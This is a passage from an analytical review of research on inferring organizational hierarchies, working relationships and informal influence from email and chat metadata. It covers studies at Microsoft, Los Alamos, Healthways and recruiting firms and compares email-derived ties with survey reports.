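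Gupte and colleagues (2011) assumed instead that "higher rank nodes are less likely to connect to lower rank nodes." In their model, writing to someone below you causes "agony." A message to someone k levels down adds k + 1 points of agony, a message to someone on the same level adds 1, and a message upward adds none. The method assigns ranks to minimize the total.

Maiya and Berger-Wolf (2009) assumed that the chance of contact falls as two people get further apart in the hierarchy. Supervisors should therefore interact most with their direct reports, and peers with each other. Their method searches for the hierarchy that makes the observed network most likely.

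Josephs and colleagues used the minimum spanning tree as a baseline. It connects everyone through the set of links with the smallest total number of messages. This is a strange way to guess an organization chart because it favors links between people who barely write to each other. They ran all four methods on each team separately and scored the results in three ways: how many links differed from the real chart, how much people's betweenness differed from its value in the real chart, and how often the method correctly identified who was a manager.

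The maximum spanning tree did best. Neither of the two methods based on a theory of communication consistently beat the baseline, even though the baseline assumed roughly the opposite of what happened at Microsoft, where people wrote most to those closest to them on the organization chart.

### Why the methods failed

The agony method can infer rank only when more mail goes in one direction than the other. Suppose two people send each other ten messages each. If they have the same rank, all 20 messages add 1 point each, for a total of 20. If one is a level above the other, the ten messages down add 2 points each and the ten messages up add none, which also totals 20, so the method can't distinguish the two cases. At Microsoft, when Josephs and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in level, they found no significant difference between the amount of mail going up and the amount going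 down. Gupte and colleagues had designed the method for online social networks, where ordinary users may follow a celebrity who never follows them back, whereas managers usually write to their staff.

Maiya and Berger-Wolf's assumption was closer to the truth, because contact fell steeply with distance on the chart, although it didn't keep falling. People at the top and bottom of a team wrote to each other more than a steady decline would predict, and these long-distance links could cause errors in the inferred hierarchy. The method's search also improves the hierarchy one step at a time and can get stuck on a mediocre answer. When Josephs and colleagues gave the method the number of emails instead of just the links, it made every employee in every team a direct report of a single unseen boss, so the researchers reported only the results without message counts.

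Microsoft employees who are far apart on the organization chart are often linked by email. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that when two people on the same level were connected by email, they were on average 10.5 steps apart on the chart, whereas two people with the same supervisor are two steps apart. The average for instant messages was 8.7, so chat followed the reporting lines somewhat more closely and might be more useful for reconstructing them.

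The six-person office shows how even the best of the methods goes wrong. The maximum spanning tree takes the links in this order:

1. M1–E1, with 50 messages. This is a real reporting line.
2. M2–E2, with 45. This is also real.
3. A–D, with 40. The assistant does report to the director.
4. A–M1, with 35. This is wrong, because M1 reports to the director.
5. A–M2, with 30. This is wrong for the same reason.

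Everyone is now connected, so the method stops before it reaches the director's links to the managers. It gets three of the five reporting lines right and places both managers under the assistant. It also can't identify who is at the top. Someone has to specify that the director is in charge; otherwise the assistant, who has three links, looks like the natural choice.

The minimum spanning tree also gets three reporting lines right in this office, though not the same three. It puts both managers under the director, because they write to the director relatively little, but it misplaces the assistant and one of the engineers. The result is partly luck in such a small example, but it shows that a real reporting line can carry little email, since a manager may need only a short weekly exchange with their own boss.

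### How to read the scores

These tests leave some doubt about how good the best method was. Josephs and colleagues considered the maximum spanning tree reasonably accurate at identifying managers, but a method can identify managers well and still assign people the wrong supervisors. In the six-person office, once someone names the director as the top, the tree correctly classifies five of the six people as managers or non-managers, mistaking only the assistant for a manager. Yet two of its five reporting lines are wrong.

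The score that counts differing links also has the flaw of rewarding methods that propose fewer links. For a team of 1,000 people with 999 reporting lines, a blank chart has 999 errors. A complete tree with 400 correct lines misses 599 and adds 599 false ones, for 1,198 errors. The blank chart scores better, although the tree would be more useful to anyone trying to understand the team. Josephs and colleagues note that this score favors Maiya and Berger-Wolf's method, which tends to propose fewer links, and penalizes the agony method, which proposes many. None of the scores directly gives the share of employees matched with the right supervisor, which would matter most to an outsider.

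Both spanning trees recovered the top of the hierarchy better than the lower levels. This may be partly because Josephs and colleagues measured recovery by counting each person's steps from the true team leader. Each wrong link along the way can add to the error, and people near the bottom have more links above them. The trees may still be useful to someone who mainly wants to identify the people near the top, provided they already know who the team leader is.

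Josephs and colleagues excluded the 16 largest teams from these results because the calculations would have taken too long. Each had more than 3,000 members and four had more than 10,000, so together they held at least 76,000 employees, more than a third of the network. I expect the methods would do worse on these teams because each employee has more possible supervisors.

Josephs and colleagues also had only one total per pair for the month, so they couldn't remove mass mailings or see who started an exchange. An analyst with more detailed data could do both, and the IETF results suggest that knowing who started an exchange could help a good deal. Josephs and colleagues propose improving on Maiya and Berger-Wolf's method by treating mail sent up the hierarchy differently from mail sent down it, and by allowing for links between distant levels. The main obstacle is computing time, since changing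 one reporting line means recalculating the distances between people across the tree.

### Organizations that are not simple trees

All of these methods assume that each person has one boss. Los Alamos National Laboratory used a form of matrix management, in which an employee has a line manager, chosen by skill, and a project manager, who directs the daily work. A program that produces a single tree must leave out one of these two relationships.

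Sims and colleagues mapped 25 days of email among 456 units at Los Alamos. In a textbook matrix organization, line managers and program managers each communicate mainly up and down their own chain, with occasional contact between the two. On the technical side of the laboratory, email instead went from management to the program offices and from there to the research groups, with relatively little passing directly between management and the groups. The program offices had become intermediaries, a role the formal structure did not require.

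Among the 20 units with the highest betweenness, 17 were operations units, which handle things like safety and buildings. Sims and colleagues think this is because these units serve almost everyone else. As with the director's assistant, a unit can be central because others need its services rather than because it directs them.

They also mapped the email within two individual groups. In the larger one, a community-detection program found two clusters. The laboratory had recently formed that group by merging two older ones, and the division still showed in the email although the chart listed a single group. The email may well have been a better guide than the chart to how the laboratory worked.

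Sims and colleagues also tried to estimate the number of management levels from announcements. In their model, a director writes to everyone, a few managers each write to a large division, and many more managers each write to a small group. They therefore estimated the shape of the hierarchy from how quickly the number of senders grows as the audience shrinks. Assuming that each manager worked directly with four managers below, they estimated about three levels between an ordinary employee and the director. The real structure had up to five, although the lowest was often unused. They considered the two roughly consistent but said their data weren't good enough for a rigorous comparison. The estimate also depends on how many managers work directly under each manager, which an outsider would have to guess.

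### Whether a method carries over to another company

Whether the threshold and centrality measure that best predict rank at one company also work at another depends on how similar the companies' email networks are. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Informal Social Networks in Firms* (Jacobs and Watts, 2021) compared 65 publicly traded US firms, using 1.8 billion messages sent by 1.4 million users. The firms differed widely on every network characteristic measured.

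Jacobs and Watts found no clear association between a firm's network and its age, industry or performance. An analyst therefore has little basis for correcting for the differences by, for instance, using one set of rules for banks and another for retailers. Size did matter, and the firms ranged from 2,000 to 200,000 employees (Jacobs, 2018, *Assembly in Populations of Social Networks*). A threshold chosen at a laboratory with a few hundred people, like HP's, would therefore need testing before being used at a company of Microsoft's size.

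Firms spread over more locations had more centralized networks, and firm size did not explain the difference. *Dynamic Silos* (2021) interprets this to mean that people in such firms need longer paths to reach information. If a few people handle the email between sites, they could have very high betweenness without being senior. A rule that correctly identified executives by betweenness at a single-campus company might mistake these people for executives.

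In *Informal Social Networks in Firms*, a talk on the same research, Jacobs concluded that earlier results from single companies were "perhaps overstated." That seems right for the studies here, most of which looked at one organization each. But Jacobs and Watts compared the shapes of networks, not the accuracy of inferences about rank. Senior people can have more contacts than their subordinates in two networks with quite different overall shapes.

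A company's network can change while its hierarchy stays the same. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared 99 companies that suddenly adopted Engage with companies that had not yet adopted it. Over the next 20 weeks, adoption increased the number of distinct links across email, chat and Engage by 12.4%. Most of the growth came from messages to many people at once, and centrality became more concentrated in a few employees. An analyst who tuned a method on the combined network before adoption would be applying it to a noticeably different network a few months later.

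None of these studies tuned a method at one company, applied it unchanged at another and checked the result against the second company's chart, which would directly test whether the method transfers. The closest is the test of the agony method at Microsoft, where an assumption borrowed from online social networks failed. An analyst could avoid the problem by tuning the method on part of the target company's own chart, as Namata did with known job titles at Enron, but would need to obtain that part first.

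## How well email ties match the relationships people report

Researchers test whether email reveals who confides in whom or who asks whom for help by surveying employees about their contacts and comparing the answers with a network built from the same people's email.

Wuchty and Uzzi compared email ties with reported relationships at a professional services firm. They had about 1.5 million internal emails, each with a single recipient, that the firm's 1,052 managers sent between July 2006 and January 2007. They surveyed only the 31 managers in one regional office, all of whom responded. Each manager could choose up to nine people from a list of the company's staff and label them as professional contacts, mentors or friends they saw outside work. The managers averaged about five ties each, and about a fifth of the ties were friendships.

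### Three ways to score a tie

Wuchty and Uzzi scored each pair of managers in three ways:

- The volume method adds up the messages in both directions.
- The reciprocation method takes the geometric mean of the two directions, as De Choudhury and colleagues did.
- The normalization method compares each link with the sender's busiest one. If a manager sends 80% of their mail to one colleague and 20% to another, the links score 1 and 0.25. The pair's score is the sum of both people's scores, so it reaches 2 if each is the other's main correspondent.

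The normalization method accounts for some people writing far more email than others. Forty messages from someone who rarely writes probably mean more than forty from someone who sends that many every day.

For each method, Wuchty and Uzzi chose the threshold that agreed best with the survey:

| Method | AUC | Reported ties found | Other pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.867 | 76.7% | 18.2% |
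| Reciprocation | 0.867 | 83.6% | 22.7% |
| Normalization | 0.891 | 75.3% | 12.2% |

All three methods were good at ranking reported ties above other pairs, and they differed little. Choosing a threshold to fit the survey could make a method look better than it is, so Wuchty and Uzzi also chose thresholds using a random half of the data and tested them on the other half. Across 1,000 repetitions, the normalization method found an average of 74.5% of the ties and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the other pairs, almost the same as its result on the full data. But both halves came from the same 31 managers, so the test doesn't show whether the threshold would work at another firm.

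An outsider usually has no survey data for tuning a threshold, so Wuchty and Uzzi also tried randomly reassigning the message counts among pairs 10,000 times and looking for links much stronger than chance would produce. With this approach, the normalization method's AUC fell only to 0.838.

### How many of the inferred ties are wrong

Even with these rates, most of the ties a method infers can be wrong, because most pairs of colleagues aren't close. Imagine a firm of 100 people in which each person has 5 real contacts and 94 other colleagues. For each person, the normalization method would find

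0.753 × 5 ≈ 3.8 real contacts

and wrongly add

0.122 × 94 ≈ 11.5 false ones.

About three in four of the inferred ties would be wrong.

This assumes that the 12.2% applies to every pair of colleagues. Wuchty and Uzzi don't say exactly which pairs it covers, and elsewhere they use "non-ties" to mean pairs who exchanged email but didn't report a relationship. If the rate covered only those pairs, and each person in the imagined firm exchanged email with 30 of the 94 other colleagues, the method would add only about 3.7 false contacts per person, and half of its ties would be right.

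The published figures suggest that the false-positive rate covers most of the office. The 31 managers form 465 pairs, and an average of about five ties each leaves roughly 390 pairs with no reported tie. The reciprocation method wrongly flagged 22.7% of these pairs, and the threshold from HP flagged 22.9%. Two different rates can be this close only if they are shares of more than 330 pairs. If so, the normalization method found about 56 real ties and 48 false ones, so just over half of the ties it found were real.

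The false-positive rate should still be lower than 12.2% in a larger firm, though it would apply to many more pairs. In an office of 31, most people probably write to most of the others at some point in six months, but in a firm of 1,000, many pairs never exchange a message, so a method based on message counts wouldn't link them.

Healthways, a healthcare company with 2,468 employees, is a real example of this. In *Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns*, Matthews, DeWan and Rula (2013) compared five months of the company's email with a survey that 1,159 employees answered. All of their methods had a false-positive rate below 0.6%, about a twentieth of the rate in Wuchty and Uzzi's office. But for every pair with a reported tie there were 333 without one, so each method still inferred between two and four false ties for every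 true one. The imagined firm's false-positive rate was unrealistic for a company of this size, but the estimate that three in four inferred ties are wrong was about right.

### Choosing a method for a purpose

Matthews and colleagues also tried three ways of turning email into ties, and found that the best one depended on what they wanted to know. The first counted emails sent to a single recipient. The second was a statistical model that estimated the chance of a tie from nine features, including file sizes, shared contacts and how evenly messages flowed in the two directions. The third ranked each person's email partners and kept the busiest ones. These were the results at the thresholds that agreed best with the survey:

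| | Message count | Nine-feature model | Busiest partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for a tie | More than 2 emails a week | Estimated chance above 9% | Each person's top 13 |
| Reported ties found | 45% | 54% | 54% |
| Median contacts per person (survey: 4) | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Match with betweenness in the survey | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Match with eigenvector centrality in the survey | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
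| Similarity in body mass index between contacts (survey: 0.27) | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The nine-feature model worked best when it counted a pair as tied if the estimated chance of a tie was at least 9%. A higher cutoff would have avoided many false ties but missed too many real ones.

The "match" rows show how well a person's position in the email network predicted their position in the survey network. A match of 0.32 means that someone one standard deviation above average in the email network was, on average, about a third of a standard deviation above average in the survey network. Eigenvector centrality, which scores people higher for having well-connected contacts, matched especially badly, with no detectable relationship to the survey measure when the email network was based on people's busiest partners. An analyst could therefore find half of the reported ties and still misidentify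 the most central people.

Matthews and colleagues also compared the networks using body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height that didn't depend on the survey network. Earlier research had found that friends tend to have similar BMIs. At Healthways, people's BMIs were even closer to those of their busiest email partners than to those of the colleagues linked to them in the survey. Some of the "false" ties may have been real relationships that the survey missed. People who email each other a lot may also have similar jobs, which affect their weight. When Matthews and colleagues included only people who had answered the survey, the gap narrowed to 0.38 for email against 0.30 for the survey, and the survey network explained the data slightly better overall.

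The three researchers concluded that email could replace surveys for some purposes, and even improve on them. They worked for Activate Networks, a network-analysis company, and for Healthways itself, so they may have had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But they also published the unfavorable error ratios.

The networks in their study changed little after about 16 weeks of email, so an analyst may learn nearly as much from a few months of records as from a longer archive, at least about relationships that don't change much.

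### Reply speed as a sign of closeness

The social score that Rowe and colleagues used at Enron treats a fast reply as a sign of the recipient's respect for the sender's importance. Wuchty and Uzzi tested another explanation, that people reply faster to those they feel close to. They found these average response times:

| Relationship | Actual average | Average after shuffling the timing |
|---|---|---|
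| Friends | 6.8 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Professional contacts, including mentors | 10.8 hours | 12.2 hours |
| Pairs with no reported tie | 49.2 hours | 71.1 hours |

Wuchty and Uzzi concluded that friends write to each other less often but reply more quickly. They saw a similar pattern in response times among MBA students, counting two students as friends if the pair shared an activity, such as a soccer team, but no classes.

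The last column casts doubt on that conclusion. To produce it, Wuchty and Uzzi scattered the emails randomly over time, so that no message was a real reply. Friends still had much shorter gaps between messages than professional contacts did. In the real data, friends replied a little more slowly than chance would predict, and professional contacts a little faster.

A likely explanation is that people who exchange a lot of mail have short gaps between messages, however those messages are timed. If so, the average pair of friends may have exchanged more mail than the average professional pair. Wuchty and Uzzi compared total volumes, so the lower volume of mail between friends could simply reflect the small number of friendships.

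They also measured the time between one person's message and the other's next message, which isn't always a reply. When two people rarely write to each other, the next message may well start a new conversation days later. This probably lengthened the average time for pairs with no reported tie.

Response times made little difference to how well the three methods found ties. They may be more useful for distinguishing kinds of relationships once an analyst knows that a tie exists. Phone records offer some support for this. *Measuring social integration and tie strength with smartphone and survey data* describes earlier research in which people felt closer to contacts with whom they had short gaps between calls or messages.

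A single fast reply is weak evidence about a relationship, because most replies are fast. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) found that more than 90% of replies arrived within a day and that the most common delay was two minutes. Replies got faster as a thread went on, except for the last one, which was much slower. An analyst comparing two people's response times would need to account for each reply's position in the thread, as well as for rank and urgency.

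### When the email and the survey disagree

Calling an email tie "false" because nobody reported it assumes that people report their contacts accurately. Bernard, Killworth and Sailer challenged that assumption in a series of studies comparing people's recollections with records of their communication. In *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V*, they concluded that what people say about their communications "bears no resemblance to their behavior."

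That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Matter Over Mind?*, Quintane and Kleinbaum (2011) reanalyzed four of the groups from those studies, including a fraternity house and a network of ham radio operators. They found moderate correlations, from 0.29 to 0.46, between what people reported and what they did.

Quintane and Kleinbaum then ran their own comparison at a childcare agency in the New York area. They asked office staff to name up to ten colleagues they worked with, and collected three months of the staff's email. Among the 23 who responded, the correlation between the two networks was 0.35, in the same range as the older studies. Limiting the comparison to contacts whom staff said they emailed didn't improve the match, so the staff seem to have been poor at remembering whom they emailed.

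The staff also disagreed about who worked together. When one person named a colleague as a work contact, the colleague named them back only 49% of the time. Working together is normally mutual, so many of these answers must have been incomplete. Studies of face-to-face contact show the same problem. According to *Contact diaries versus wearable proximity sensors in measuring contact patterns*, the share of contacts that both people reported was 68.8% at a conference but only 23.5% at a US high school. An email method can't be expected to match survey answers perfectly when the answers are this inconsistent.

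Some survey errors are systematic. At the childcare agency, each step up a four-level hierarchy roughly doubled the number of colleagues who named a person, but senior people did not receive email from more colleagues. Quintane and Kleinbaum concluded that staff overstated their ties to people of high status. One supervisor named other supervisors and directors but left out his own staff until the interviewer asked about them. *Mutual Assent or Unilateral Nomination?* (2018) also found that people have a small but consistent tendency to report ties of their own that don't exist.

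This bias could make a survey more useful than email for inferring rank. If people name their superiors more readily than their subordinates, the people named most often will tend to be senior. This result is tentative because there were only 23 respondents, and at Microsoft, where Josephs and colleagues had far more data, senior people did have more email contacts.

People also tend to remember lasting relationships better than occasional contacts. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987) showed in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy* that recall errors follow predictable patterns, which Quintane and Kleinbaum describe as a bias toward stable, long-term interactions. *Contact patterns in a high school* (2015), which used wearable sensors, similarly found that students spent time near many people they didn't report as friends, but that every pair with enough total contact time had named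 each other.

A survey that omits a weak email tie is often a reasonable guide, because the contact probably didn't matter much to either person. A strong email tie that nobody reports is harder to interpret. Quintane and Kleinbaum give the example of a professional who exchanges many emails with an administrative assistant but, if asked, might dismiss the exchanges as purely administrative. Both the email data and the survey are accurate in this case, since the professional is in constant contact with the assistant but doesn't consider the relationship important.

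The match also depends on what the survey asks. Healthways asked its employees whom they spent free time with, discussed personal matters with, went to for health advice and would join in outside activities, but not whom they worked with. Many of the "false" ties were probably real working relationships, which an analyst studying how work gets done would count as successes. More than half of the employees also didn't answer the survey. When Matthews and colleagues left them out, the correlation between email and survey ties rose from about 0.36 to about 0.44.

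Quintane and Kleinbaum recommend email for studying how information flows and surveys for studying relationships that depend on perception, such as trust, advice and influence. That seems sensible, but it suggests that metadata alone would be a poor guide to informal influence, which depends a good deal on whom people listen to.

### Conversations, calls and chat

Email can also miss a relationship if two people mostly talk in person. In *Email may not reflect the social network*, Grippa and Zilli (2006) collected the mailboxes of 25 students and researchers, half of a university department, and asked them weekly for seven weeks how often they used other channels. Face-to-face conversation was the most common. People who worked in the same place, were peers or shared a project were more likely to talk in person or use chat. These are often the closest working relationships, so email may understate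 the ties an analyst most wants to find.

Wuchty and Uzzi found that deleting up to half of the emails at random barely affected their methods. This suggests the methods can tolerate random gaps in a log, but conversations don't replace email at random. If two colleagues at neighboring desks always talk instead of emailing, no threshold will recover their tie from an email log.

Quintane and Kleinbaum chose the childcare agency partly because the staff at its central office mostly worked in closed rooms and relied on email. Even there, people were less likely to answer an email from someone in their own group than one from another group, possibly because they answered in person instead. If so, an analyst who read a missing reply as a sign of distance would mistake close colleagues for distant ones.

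Records from newer workplace software fill some of these gaps. *Large-Scale Analysis of New Employee Network Dynamics* (2023) used records of remote meetings and instant messages at Microsoft as well as email. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could also distinguish one-on-one conversations from group ones and see who had viewed or reacted to a post on the internal social network. Someone with all of these records would miss fewer relationships than someone with only an email log, but would still miss conversations in the corridor. Someone with only a single mailbox would also miss the chats and meetings.

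## Whether network position reveals influence and decision-making

In 1990 the organizational researcher David Krackhardt published a study of a small firm that sold, installed and maintained computer systems. Of its 36 employees, 33 completed his questionnaire. They said whom they would go to for help or advice at work and whom they considered a personal friend. They also described the same ties among their colleagues, so each respondent supplied a map of the whole firm. Krackhardt compared each map with the "actual" network, which he built from the answers of the two people in each tie, and then looked at how much power colleagues thought each employee had.

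Krackhardt found that employees who knew more accurately who went to whom for advice had more power in their colleagues' eyes, even after he accounted for their formal rank and their own position in the networks. He found no such link for accuracy about friendships.

If knowing who advises whom gives a person power, a map drawn from email might also give them power, as long as it captured advice. But Krackhardt studied only one small firm and measured reputation for power, which may differ from actual influence over decisions. He also measured accuracy and power at the same time, so the powerful employees may have known more because people told them more.

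Kilduff and Krackhardt (2008), in *Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power*, add that someone trying to anticipate resistance to a plan would want to know not only who is powerful, but also whether the powerful people act together, which groups they represent and whom each can influence. A centrality score doesn't measure the last three.

### Whether power makes people more accurate

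*Individuals' Formal Power in Groups and Their Social Network Accuracy* (Marineau, Labianca and colleagues, 2013) cites two earlier studies in which people with power knew the network less well than others did. In Casciaro (1998), people in higher formal positions were less accurate about advice and friendship ties. In an experiment by Simpson, Markovsky and Steketee (2011), people with power made more mistakes when learning who influenced whom. A common explanation is that powerful people depend less on others and so give them less attention.

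Marineau and colleagues ran their own test at a US call center that handled technical problems with coffee machines and other restaurant equipment. In two work groups, 39 people, including 10 managers, filled in grids showing who was friends with whom, who disliked whom, and who trusted or distrusted whom to get a task done. Across the whole group, managers were more accurate than other staff only about who disliked whom.

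Managers were especially accurate about how their own subordinates were regarded by colleagues. They also had a better idea than other staff of who disliked, trusted or distrusted them. Managers seem to watch for trouble in particular. One described hesitating to put two "fantastic guys" in an event together because they would argue even when they were saying the same thing.

Accuracy was low for nearly everyone. Marineau and colleagues scored each person's map, leaving out the person's own ties, as

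accuracy = ties that were both perceived and real / ties that were perceived, real or both.

The average score was 0.18 for trust, 0.14 for friendship, 0.09 for distrust and 0.04 for dislike. On average, people thought that 24% of possible friendships existed. If the real network was about as dense, someone who marked 24% of the pairs at random would also have scored about 0.14 for friendship.

The best email method that Wuchty and Uzzi tested in a regional office would score roughly 0.45 by the same formula. This comparison favors email, because they chose the threshold to fit the survey and didn't have to guess the direction of a tie. Still, an email map doesn't have to be very good to be more accurate than what most colleagues know about each other.

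Feeling powerful may also make people miss gaps in their networks. For *The Paradox of Agency*, Landis, Kilduff and colleagues (2018) asked 162 employees of a media agency which colleagues they went to for advice and which of those colleagues went to one another. They then compared the answers with the colleagues' own reports. People who felt more powerful saw fewer gaps among their advisers, even when the actual number of gaps was the same. Higher formal rank was associated with seeing more gaps. In a follow-up experiment, people made to feel powerful also saw fewer gaps than existed, yet were more willing to act as go-betweens.

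This evidence weakens the idea that power automatically brings an accurate view of the network, though it doesn't prove Krackhardt's interpretation. Proving it would require following people over time to see whether those who learn the network then gain power. Measuring rank, reputation and the feeling of power separately would also help, since Landis and colleagues found opposite results for two of them.

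### Advice, trust and communication

*Informal Networks* (Krackhardt and Hanson, 1993) distinguishes three networks that managers often treat as one. The advice network shows whom people depend on to solve problems and provide technical information. The trust network shows who shares delicate political information and who backs whom in a crisis. The communication network shows who regularly talks about work. An analyst maps these networks by asking employees questions such as whom they go to for help at least once a week, or whom they would recruit to support an unpopular proposal.

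One of their cases, told under invented names, comes from a California computer company. The chief executive, David Leers, set up a strategy task force and chose Tom Harris, a respected eight-year veteran, to lead it. The task force was deadlocked within two months. A survey then showed that Harris was central in the advice network but had only one link in the trust network. People wanted his technical help but didn't trust him to take their ideas seriously, so they defended their own departments. Leers added a second leader, Bill Benson, who was central in the trust network, and the group soon began to make progress.

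Leers also misjudged Jim Calder, the head of the division that brought in the most revenue. He drew Calder at the center of the division's trust network, but Calder was on its margins and regularly told people they were stupid. Krackhardt and Hanson say that senior managers often assume that people who work together will come to trust each other. An analyst who treated a large volume of email as a sign of trust would make the same assumption.

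Message counts can't separate the three networks because different kinds of exchange can produce the same counts. In the six-person office, suppose manager M1 and engineer E1 each sent 25 of the 50 messages they exchanged. E1 may be asking questions that M1 answers, which would make M1 the adviser. M1 may be asking the questions, which would make E1 the adviser. Or M1 may be assigning tasks and E1 reporting that they are done, with no advice involved. Knowing who started each thread would distinguish the first case from the other two, but not the second from the third.

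Trust is probably even harder to detect, because people have good reason to keep delicate political information out of email. Harris would presumably have looked important in a message log because many colleagues relied on him, and Leers could not have foreseen the task force's problems from the message counts.

Labun (2012), in *Social Networks and Informal Power in Organizations*, retells a more extreme case from a study by Burt and Ronchi (1990). Managers at an industrial plant fired a man while cutting costs, unaware that many workers owed him their jobs and would need his references to get new ones. Shootings, bomb threats and leaks of confidential documents followed. His influence came from favors, some presumably years old, so a log of recent messages might have shown that he knew a lot of people but not what they owed him.

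Metadata is more useful for showing whether communication goes both ways. Krackhardt and Hanson studied 24 branches of a bank whose management had told everyone to communicate more. The number of ties didn't distinguish the most profitable branches, but branches where people at all levels communicated in both directions were 70% more profitable than those with one-way communication between superiors and staff. In one weaker branch, many tellers said they talked to a supervisor about work every day, but the supervisor reported daily work conversations with only half of them. An email log can show whether a message got an answer, although a one-word acknowledgment counts the same as a useful explanation. The article doesn't establish that two-way communication raised profits, since people may talk more easily in a branch that is already profitable.

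At another bank, a loan officer had irreplaceable expertise and a close relationship with the bank's largest client, but a manager concluded that the officer was expendable because the officer had no links in the trust network. An email log might have prevented this error, but only if the analyst kept the external mail, which Tyler and colleagues removed at HP.

### A failed union drive

Some months after Krackhardt's survey, employees at the computer firm tried to form a union but lost the vote. According to Yang's lecture slides, *Social Network Analysis*, union representatives spent much of their time with two employees, Hal and Jack, who were peripheral in both the advice and friendship networks. They spent little time with Chris, who was central in the friendship network and privately supported the union. Chris resigned ten days before the vote to avoid taking part and came back two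 days after it.

Yang concludes that a map of the network would have put the representatives in a better position. It might have, since Chris could have reached people whom Hal and Jack couldn't. But Chris also had close friends who opposed the union, so the ties that made Chris a promising ally also made it hard for Chris to take sides. The organizers could have identified Chris from a centrality score, but to see this conflict they would have needed to know where Chris's friends stood. One vote is also not enough evidence that a different approach would have won, especially as the firm's three top managers opposed the union.

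An email log would probably have been a worse guide than the friendship survey. Chris's friendships and support for the union may not have produced much work email, and people organizing a union have reason to avoid the company's servers.

### Email position and performance

Performance is easier to check than influence in recruiting firms, because they can credit contracts and revenue to individual recruiters. In *The Social Network within a Management Recruiting Firm*, Gandal, King and Van Alstyne combined such records with email data. The size of a recruiter's internal email network, meaning the number of colleagues they wrote to, was more closely correlated with output than the number of messages, the time spent communicating or the size of the external network.

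*Networks, Information & Social Capital* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2008) examines why network position might matter. A long-standing theory holds that people do better when their contacts don't know each other, because such contacts bring different information. Most earlier research had inferred this from the link between networks and success, without looking at what information people received. Aral and Van Alstyne analyzed both the topics and the senders of emails at a medium-sized executive recruiting firm.

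In a study of recruiters, those with more diverse networks received more novel information, and novel information predicted performance. But as a recruiter's network became more diverse, less communication flowed through each tie.

A small invented example shows how this trade-off works. Recruiter X has four contacts on one team, who each send 10 pieces of information a month. Recruiter Y has four contacts on four different teams, who each send only 4, but never repeat each other. Y gets 16 new pieces a month. X gets 40 in total, of which some share r repeats what another contact has already sent, so the number of new ones is

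40 × (1 − r).

If half of X's information is repetition, X gets 20 new pieces and does better than Y. If 70% is repetition, X gets only 12 and does worse. The two do equally well when 60% of X's information is repetition.

Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, describe when a diverse network is worth having despite this drawback. It helps most when contacts' information overlaps little, when each contact knows about only a few topics, and when what they know changes slowly. If a contact's knowledge changes quickly, frequent messages from that person can keep bringing news. The same network structure could therefore help in one job and hinder in another, and a log without message text gives little indication of which.

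In the 2008 study, novel information brought diminishing gains, and beyond a certain level, more of it was associated with worse performance. Ranking recruiters by the diversity of their contacts would therefore probably overrate some of those at the top.

The firm was unusually well suited to this research because its recruiters often worked in different places and rarely used instant messages, so email carried much of their communication. At a company where people mostly talk in person, position in the email network might be a much weaker indicator of performance. An analyst could measure the diversity of a network from metadata, but needed the messages' content to measure how novel the information was.

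### Finding a successor and predicting a departure

*Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* (2025) describes an attempt to use email to find internal candidates to replace an employee who has left. The data covered 192,537 emails among 1,518 employees at a mid-sized company over about six months. It included subject lines but not message bodies.

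The program built two networks. The first, a communication network, linked employees who had exchanged email and weighted each link by the number of messages. The second linked employees whose subject lines covered similar topics, even if they had never written to each other. A neural network learned a description of each employee from each network, then learned how much weight to give the two descriptions. It gave the communication network 88% of the weight for sales and marketing, but split the weight more evenly for research jobs.

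The best version of the program put a suitable candidate among its top 100 suggestions in 40.9% of tests and among its top 30 in 16.1%. The figures for a simple scoring formula were 7.4% and 2.3%. If each test had a single right answer, choosing at random from 1,518 people would succeed 6.6% and 2.0% of the time. By that measure, the formula was barely better than chance, and the best version was about six times better than chance in the top 100.

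These figures don't show that the program can find good successors. A candidate counted as suitable if the company's personnel records gave them the same job family and role as the departed employee. Nobody checked whether managers would have chosen these candidates or whether the candidates would have done the job well. The personnel department could also have listed people with the same job family and role from its own records.

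The study is more informative about how much network position reveals on its own. Its researchers tried to predict each employee's job family (such as research or sales) and role from four centrality measures, from subject lines, and from both. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false ones:

| Information used | Job family | Role |
|---|---|---|
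| Four centrality measures | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Subject lines | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Network position added very little once the program had the subject lines. It may still matter for how well someone would do in a new job, but these tests couldn't detect that.

An employee's position in an email network may also change before they leave. According to the talent study's review of earlier work, Gloor and colleagues (2017) linked shifts in managers' centrality to later resignations, and Yuan and colleagues (2015) found that employees' positions in an email network correlated with both turnover and promotion. Such a shift could be a warning sign of a resignation without causing it. A manager who has decided to leave may stop joining new projects, or may write to many people to hand over work. But a reorganization or a long illness could change the same measures in someone with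 no plans to leave.

### What causes what

A recruiter with many contacts may win more contracts because the contacts pass on useful leads. Winning contracts can also lead to more contacts, since it creates more work to coordinate and colleagues may seek out someone they think is good at the job. Rank can produce the same pattern because senior people tend to have both more contacts and more valuable clients.

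Aral and Van Alstyne's results address some of these alternatives. Recruiters' age, gender, education and industry experience had little effect on their access to diverse information, so their networks weren't simply a proxy for those characteristics. This doesn't rule out differences in skill, which are harder to measure. Network diversity also predicted performance after the researchers accounted for novel information. They saw this as a sign that diverse networks have other benefits, but one would also expect it if better recruiters attracted more varied contacts.

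Labun repeatedly surveyed the same people at two organizations to study how colleagues came to regard each other as powerful. Following them over time makes it easier to see what came first. The first group was 17 managers at a German paper factory, surveyed four times between 1995 and 1997. Managers tended to see people they trusted as powerful. Those who already had a reputation for power gained more of it, and so did those whom a superior trusted.

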